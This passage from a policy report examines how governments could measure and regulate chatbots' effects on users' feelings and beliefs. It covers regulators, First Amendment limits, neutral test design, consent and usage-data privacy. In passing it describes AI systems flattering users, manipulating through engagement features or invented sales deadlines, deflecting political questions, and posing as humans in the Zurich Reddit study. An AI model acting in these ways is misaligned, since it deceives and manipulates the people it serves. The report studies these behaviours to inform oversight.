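| Security, such as AISI or CAISI | Early access to frontier models | No power to compel developers, and little access to finished products |
| Health, such as the FDA | Experience in judging clinical trials and side effects | Limited authority over chatbots that claim no medical benefit |
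| Consumer protection, such as the FTC | Power to demand company records and act against misleading claims | Usually acts after a product is on sale |
| Online safety, such as Britain's Ofcom | Experience in checking how platforms protect children | A law designed mainly for search engines and services where users share content |

Health and consumer regulators have the more useful strengths for assessing emotional reliance. A health regulator knows how to weigh a small average benefit against a rare side effect, and a new chatbot might well have both. A consumer regulator can obtain usage records and internal studies that a company would not publish. But the FDA would need authority over products sold for companionship or office work, and the FTC would need staff who could design or judge trials.

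Critics of regulation worry about adding another set of rules. The Virginia commission counted around 100 chatbot bills in American legislatures in 2026, of which 16 became law. Ambrose warns that a patchwork of laws would complicate compliance without protecting children. A single federal test of reliance could reduce that burden if states accepted its results, but otherwise it would add one more requirement for companies.

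Security bodies such as AISI could still check a new model for deception and persuasion before release, and warn a health or consumer regulator if the model was also much warmer or more flattering than the last one. The regulator could then ask the company for usage records and commission a longer trial of the product.

That arrangement could damage the cooperation it depends on. Companies give AISI early access voluntarily, and they might share less if they expected its findings to reach a regulator with the power to fine them. A law could prevent this by making access compulsory, but the US Congress has yet to agree on a bill even for catastrophic risks. *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that members of both parties formed a caucus in November 2026 to work on AI safety legislation. The caucus could also take up effects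 on users.

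## Should governments judge influence on beliefs and feelings?

Governments have a reasonable case for measuring how AI systems influence people, and a much weaker one for blocking a model because it persuades well. The main objections concern free speech, political bias, adults' right to choose and the treatment of people in the tests, and even accurate tests would not remove them. They are strongest where a law requires testing or allows a result to block a release. No American law does either on the basis of how persuasive an ordinary chatbot is, so courts have ruled only on related questions.

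### Is chatbot output protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, but courts have not settled whether it protects what a chatbot writes. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, the Free Speech Center reports. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court has reviewed the question, as *The Listener’s First Amendment* points out. Other courts are still hearing it, including in a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, which Law360 covers in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

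Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, gives two grounds for protecting chatbot output under the First Amendment. The first is that people have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and the second is that AI companies have a right to editorial control over choices such as training data and guardrails. The first doesn't require a chatbot to have rights of its own, just as Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he has no rights under their constitution.

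The second ground could affect tests for sycophancy. At a September panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Barthold argued that how strongly a model pushes back against a user is an expressive decision. On this view, a rule that made a developer change this would resemble ordering a newspaper to write sterner editorials. Barthold works for NetChoice, a trade association that has challenged several state laws on these grounds. On the same panel, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said some of what developers do is expressive but much is not. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* questions whether the amendment covers chatbots' conversations with children at all.

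Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour restricting dangerous models but expect courts to protect text that people use a model to produce. They think a model's weights are probably unprotected, because weights instruct a machine rather than communicate ideas between people. A ban on releasing a model could still be challenged, since it would also keep users from the text the model would produce.

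### Measuring, publishing and blocking

American courts examine some laws on speech more closely than others. Strict scrutiny usually applies when a law depends on what someone says. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny, common for advertising, requires a substantial interest and a law no broader than necessary. The most lenient test, named after the Supreme Court case *Zauderer*, covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial.

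A rule's chances therefore depend on what it makes a company do.

| Requirement | Version more likely to survive | Version more likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Run a defined trial and give the regulator the figures | Decide which ideas could harm users and plan to remove them |
| Publish | State the size of the effect and how the company measured it | Call its own product manipulative or addictive |
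| Block release | Stop a model that gives attackers dangerous help | Stop a model because it changes many minds |

The closest precedent on measurement is *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A state law required online businesses to report whether their products could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content, and to plan how to reduce that risk before children used the products. The court held that this probably violated the First Amendment because companies would have to form opinions on contested subjects, such as whether extra material on eating disorders was harmful, and then act as the state's censors. Keeping the reports confidential did not remove the violation, because the law still compelled companies to write them.

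But the court added that a duty to measure and disclose certain other risks "might not create a problem". It contrasted the children's law with a privacy rule that only required companies to count users' requests, such as those to delete data. A duty to report average changes on a loneliness scale looks more like the privacy rule. Persuasion is a harder case because it means measuring the effect of ideas. Opponents may object even to reporting neutral figures. Coleman (2026), presenting to Kentucky legislators for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), listed risk assessments among the requirements that can compel speech.

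A government could avoid much of the compelled-speech problem by running the trial itself. The company would have to provide access to the model but wouldn't have to write an opinion about it.

Vague wording is another danger. When the children's law came back to the Ninth Circuit, the court let parts of it take effect but found the phrase "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being too vague (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, 2026). Johnson (2026) explains in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that it was unclear whether the phrase covered sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings. A law that named a scale, a period and a size of change would be clearer.

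Publication also involves making a public statement, which the company may not want to do. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to a California law on disclosing training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law, but applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* test and warned that xAI might still win. The case is on appeal.

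Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, such as the trial result "Support for the policy rose by 12 points among 2,000 adults", instead of judgements, such as "This chatbot causes emotional dependence". A warning based on such a judgement can be hard to defend in court when scientists disagree. The Ninth Circuit upheld a notice about mobile phone radiation, but courts have struck down cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disputed the risk. The evidence on reliance is at least as unsettled as the evidence on glyphosate.

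Blocking a release is the hardest measure to justify. Mark and Scher compare a licence for AI models to an administrative prior restraint, a system in which officials must approve speech beforehand. Such a system normally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify any refusal. Google DeepMind's manipulation level isn't defined by a number, so a law that copied it would probably not provide a clear standard. Even a 30-day delay would need these safeguards unless a court considered the rule content-neutral.

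A rule based on how far speech changes listeners' minds would likely face strict scrutiny, because the Supreme Court held in *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992) that listeners' reaction to speech is not a content-neutral basis for regulation. A government could argue that a persuasion limit is neutral because it applies to every opinion, much like the concert volume controls the court allowed in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989). But unlike loud music that disturbs the neighbours, an argument persuades through its content.

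The government would then need a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think preventing AI-assisted biological weapons could qualify, because the Supreme Court has upheld limits on support for terrorist groups without proof of an imminent attack. They also note that the court has protected spending to influence elections and has refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. Delaying a model because it changes minds about housing policy would therefore probably fail that test, especially if human campaigners remained free to do the same.

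Deception in selling is easier to regulate, because misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection. A rule could target a chatbot that invents a deadline to sell a subscription. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, similarly argues that a rule's aim and its effect on speech are what matter. A rule against deceptive selling would barely affect political persuasion that uses true but selective facts.

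Rules on emotional design may face the same obstacle as rules on persuasion. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not require social media companies to hide "like" counts from minors by default. The court treated the rule as based on content and found that less restrictive ways to protect minors' mental health existed. A ban on chatbots saying "I missed you" would regulate words even more directly.

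These limits come from American law. The European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on expression that are necessary in a democratic society for aims such as protecting health. European governments therefore have more room to act, though they would still have to show that a restriction was proportionate.

### Who decides what is manipulative?

A government that can label influence as manipulation could use the label against views it dislikes. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that if chatbot output had no constitutional protection, officials could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. Laws against deception can also become laws against criticism. Manney (2026) reports in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* that a judge blocked Montana's law on political deepfakes over concerns about viewpoint discrimination.

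In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models used for comparison. Concern about such models is reasonable. Mark and Scher give the example of DeepSeek's R1, which changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests.

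The weakness of CAISI's evaluation is its choice of questions. CAISI tested how often models repeated one foreign government's narratives, but not how often they repeated misleading claims by the American government. The results could show that DeepSeek's models favoured Beijing more than the others did, but not that the others were politically neutral.

The July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* shows how a government can build a political position into a definition of neutrality. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. But it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, so developers seeking contracts know which departures from neutrality worry the government most.

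The order binds agencies when they buy models. Companies can still sell other models to the public, and a government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to restrict what others may read. If officials used the same definition to decide which models could be released, the definition would affect every user.

Officials who can delay a product can also pressure a company without formally finding bias. After the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that this had effectively created a licensing regime. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, makes a similar argument about the administration's "voluntary" reviews. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warns that officials could use approval to punish companies they dislike. None of this shows that the June decision was political,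 but a vague manipulation test would give officials another reason to intervene.

### What China's rules show

The Cyberspace Administration of China has a leading role in regulating both emotional dependence on AI and political content. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". The James Madison Institute, which opposes government vetting of models in the United States, says the Chinese government has a veto over which AI products people can use and what those products may say.

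The political tests are more exact than the safety assessment for companion chatbots. A 2024 technical standard for generative AI calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering politics as well as discrimination and other harms, and for acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample. The companion assessment has no pass mark for dependence. Chinese regulators can specify detailed tests, but they have not done so for the effect on users' relationships.

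China has both political controls and rules on users' dependence on chatbots, and the danger is that a single regulator has power over both. A company that depends on the regulator's goodwill may remove a lawful but unwelcome chatbot and cite user protection, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the real reason. This doesn't prove that protecting users leads to censorship, because China's political controls are much older than its rules on dependence, and a democratic government could adopt rules on dependence without the political controls.

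### Making a test politically neutral

One safeguard is to have the model argue both sides of every issue, with participants assigned to a side at random. Suppose that a model moves people by 12 points when it argues for a higher minimum wage and by 6 points when it argues against:

strength = (12 + 6) ÷ 2 = 9 points

lean = 12 − 6 = 6 points

A regulator could limit how persuasive a model can be, whichever side it argues for, and publish how much more persuasive it is for one side than the other, averaged over many issues. But a difference isn't always bias, since a model should be more persuasive when arguing that vaccines don't cause autism than when arguing that they do, because the evidence is much better. Requiring equal success would reward weaker arguments for true claims.

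Testers can avoid part of this problem by measuring how a model persuades and whether its claims are accurate. They could count invented facts, false urgency and hidden sales motives, whichever opinion the model was defending. They could check the judges for political bias by giving them pairs of messages with the same structure but opposite politics. If the judges marked 30 per cent of the conservative messages as manipulative and only 20 per cent of the progressive ones, testers would need to correct the scoring before using it on a model.

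Careful judges would still disagree about some cases. A warning about climate change or immigration may seem proportionate to one person and alarmist to another. A politically diverse panel could report its disagreements, and a rule could count only claims that nearly all members considered false. That would make political misuse harder but would miss subtle manipulation.

Independent testers and published protocols would help too. A protocol could fix the issues, sample size, scoring and threshold before anyone saw the results. The AI Security Institute does not publish all its methods because some of its work is sensitive. Secrecy is easier to defend for tests involving biological weapons than for a trial of whether an AI changes people's views on taxes. Publishing every question in advance would let developers train for the test, but testers could release the questions afterwards and use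 new ones next time. Someone would still have to appoint the testers and choose the threshold, and no protocol can keep politics out of those decisions.

### Adults who choose companionship or persuasion

Many adults know that a companion chatbot is software and still want its company. Others ask an AI to argue with them, for instance to test a belief or quit smoking. A regulator that treated every strong attachment or change of mind as harm would override these choices.

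American courts have often assumed that adults can judge words for themselves. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), an article for FIRE, cites a 1959 case in which a visitor drowned after a man taunted him into jumping into a water-filled trench. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the taunter owed no duty to an adult in full possession of his faculties. In a later case, a mother blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide. The appeals court feared that the only practicable way to keep the game from "mentally fragile" people would be to stop selling it.

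A release limit based on emotional reliance has the same difficulty, since it would take a chatbot away from people who benefit from it as well as those who don't. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* observes that what is a harmless comfort for one person may become a dependency for another. When Chinese companies closed their custom personas, some users grieved while some parents of young children were relieved.

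These precedents are limited because they concern lawsuits for damages, not a duty to measure effects, and because a child or a person with psychosis may not be in full possession of their faculties. Tone accepts that a chatbot differs from a book because it keeps up a conversation and gives individual guidance. A chatbot can also adjust its next sentence to keep a particular user engaged, which a game manual can't do.

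Engagement-driven design weakens the argument that people choose these products, because continued use may no longer show what they want. In the month-long British trial, some participants liked their chatbot less over time but felt sadder when conversations ended. A user may also choose a product and then have no say in an update that makes it harder to leave. People can agree to be persuaded, as when they ask for a counterargument, but they haven't agreed to it if their shopping assistant has a secret political goal.

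A test could use people's own goals as its standard. Participants would first say how long they wanted to spend with a chatbot, and researchers would then randomly give them a version with or without features such as emotional farewells. Suppose that people with these features overshot their goal by 28 minutes a day, and people without them by 12:

unwanted use linked to the features = 28 − 12 = 16 minutes a day

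This avoids having an official decide how much companionship is healthy. It isn't perfect. A lonely person may use the chatbot for longer simply because it was better than expected, and someone who has become dependent may sincerely say they are content. Researchers could ask again after a week's break, but if people answered differently, their answers alone wouldn't show whether they missed the chatbot or had regained perspective.

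A month with a friendlier chatbot raised attachment but did not measurably worsen average well-being. Present evidence therefore supports informing adults and giving them controls more than taking the product away. Ambrose goes further and advises against regulating time limits at all. A time limit that users can turn on and off themselves would address much of that objection.

### Consent, deception and debriefing

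Tests of influence can wrong the people they are meant to protect. Informed consent normally means that people know what a study involves, understand its risks and can leave without penalty. Announcing the model's goal could change how people respond, but a trial that hides the goal is hard to reconcile with informed consent.

In 2025, moderators of a Reddit forum for debating opinions objected that University of Zurich researchers had used AI accounts to argue with its users without telling them. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim. After the objection, the researchers decided not to publish the results. The experiment was more realistic than a paid survey, but only because it gave people no choice about taking part.

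Ethics committees can allow deception when a study needs it, the risk is low and researchers explain it afterwards. Participants could agree in advance to a study that may contain misleading information, without learning which part is false. At the debriefing, researchers would correct the falsehoods, let people withdraw their data and check whether anyone still believed the false claims. They would have to give further help to those who did, since an explanation doesn't always undo an impression.

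Vulnerable participants need more protection. Children need a parent's permission and should also agree themselves, while people with severe depression may need a clinician to confirm that they can consent. Researchers could start a trial with limited exposure, have a crisis worker on call and give an outside monitor the power to stop it. They should also plan how to end the trial, because taking an AI companion away may hurt the people who became most attached. Excluding vulnerable people would be safer for them, but researchers would then learn little about the users who cause most concern.

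In the United States, federal rules on ethics review mainly cover research that the government conducts or funds and studies of medical products, so company experiments can fall outside them. A law that required developers to test for emotional reliance should also require independent ethics review, because it could otherwise push companies to run risky experiments on their customers.

### The privacy cost of usage data

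Studying real conversations avoids deceiving volunteers, but the records may contain details of illnesses, affairs or crimes. They also describe friends and relatives who never agreed to be studied. Accepting a product's terms of service is weak consent to having a government researcher read such messages.

The purpose of government access to usage data also matters. The AI Security Institute plans to analyse usage data on criminal prompts with developers and law enforcement. This work is separate from its research on emotional effects, but users might be less frank with a chatbot if they thought data collected for one could be used for the other. A law could forbid using well-being data for policing except when there is an immediate threat to life.

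A company could also run the analysis on its own servers and release only totals. Differential privacy, a mathematical method for hiding any one person's contribution, adds random noise to each total:

reported count = true count + random noise

When each user is counted at most once, a common version of the method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, this is about 14 users. An error of that size hardly matters if 5,000 users show signs of dependence, but it makes the count useless if 8 users have had a psychiatric crisis.

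Studying rare and severe harms would therefore still require closer access to individual records, ideally from users who had given separate consent. But the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and someone in a crisis may be unable to consent. To study minors, researchers would also need to know which users are minors. Ambrose objects that age checks make companies collect more personal information, and proposes that parents set a child flag on a device instead. The flag would reveal less, but it would miss every child whose parents had not switched it on.
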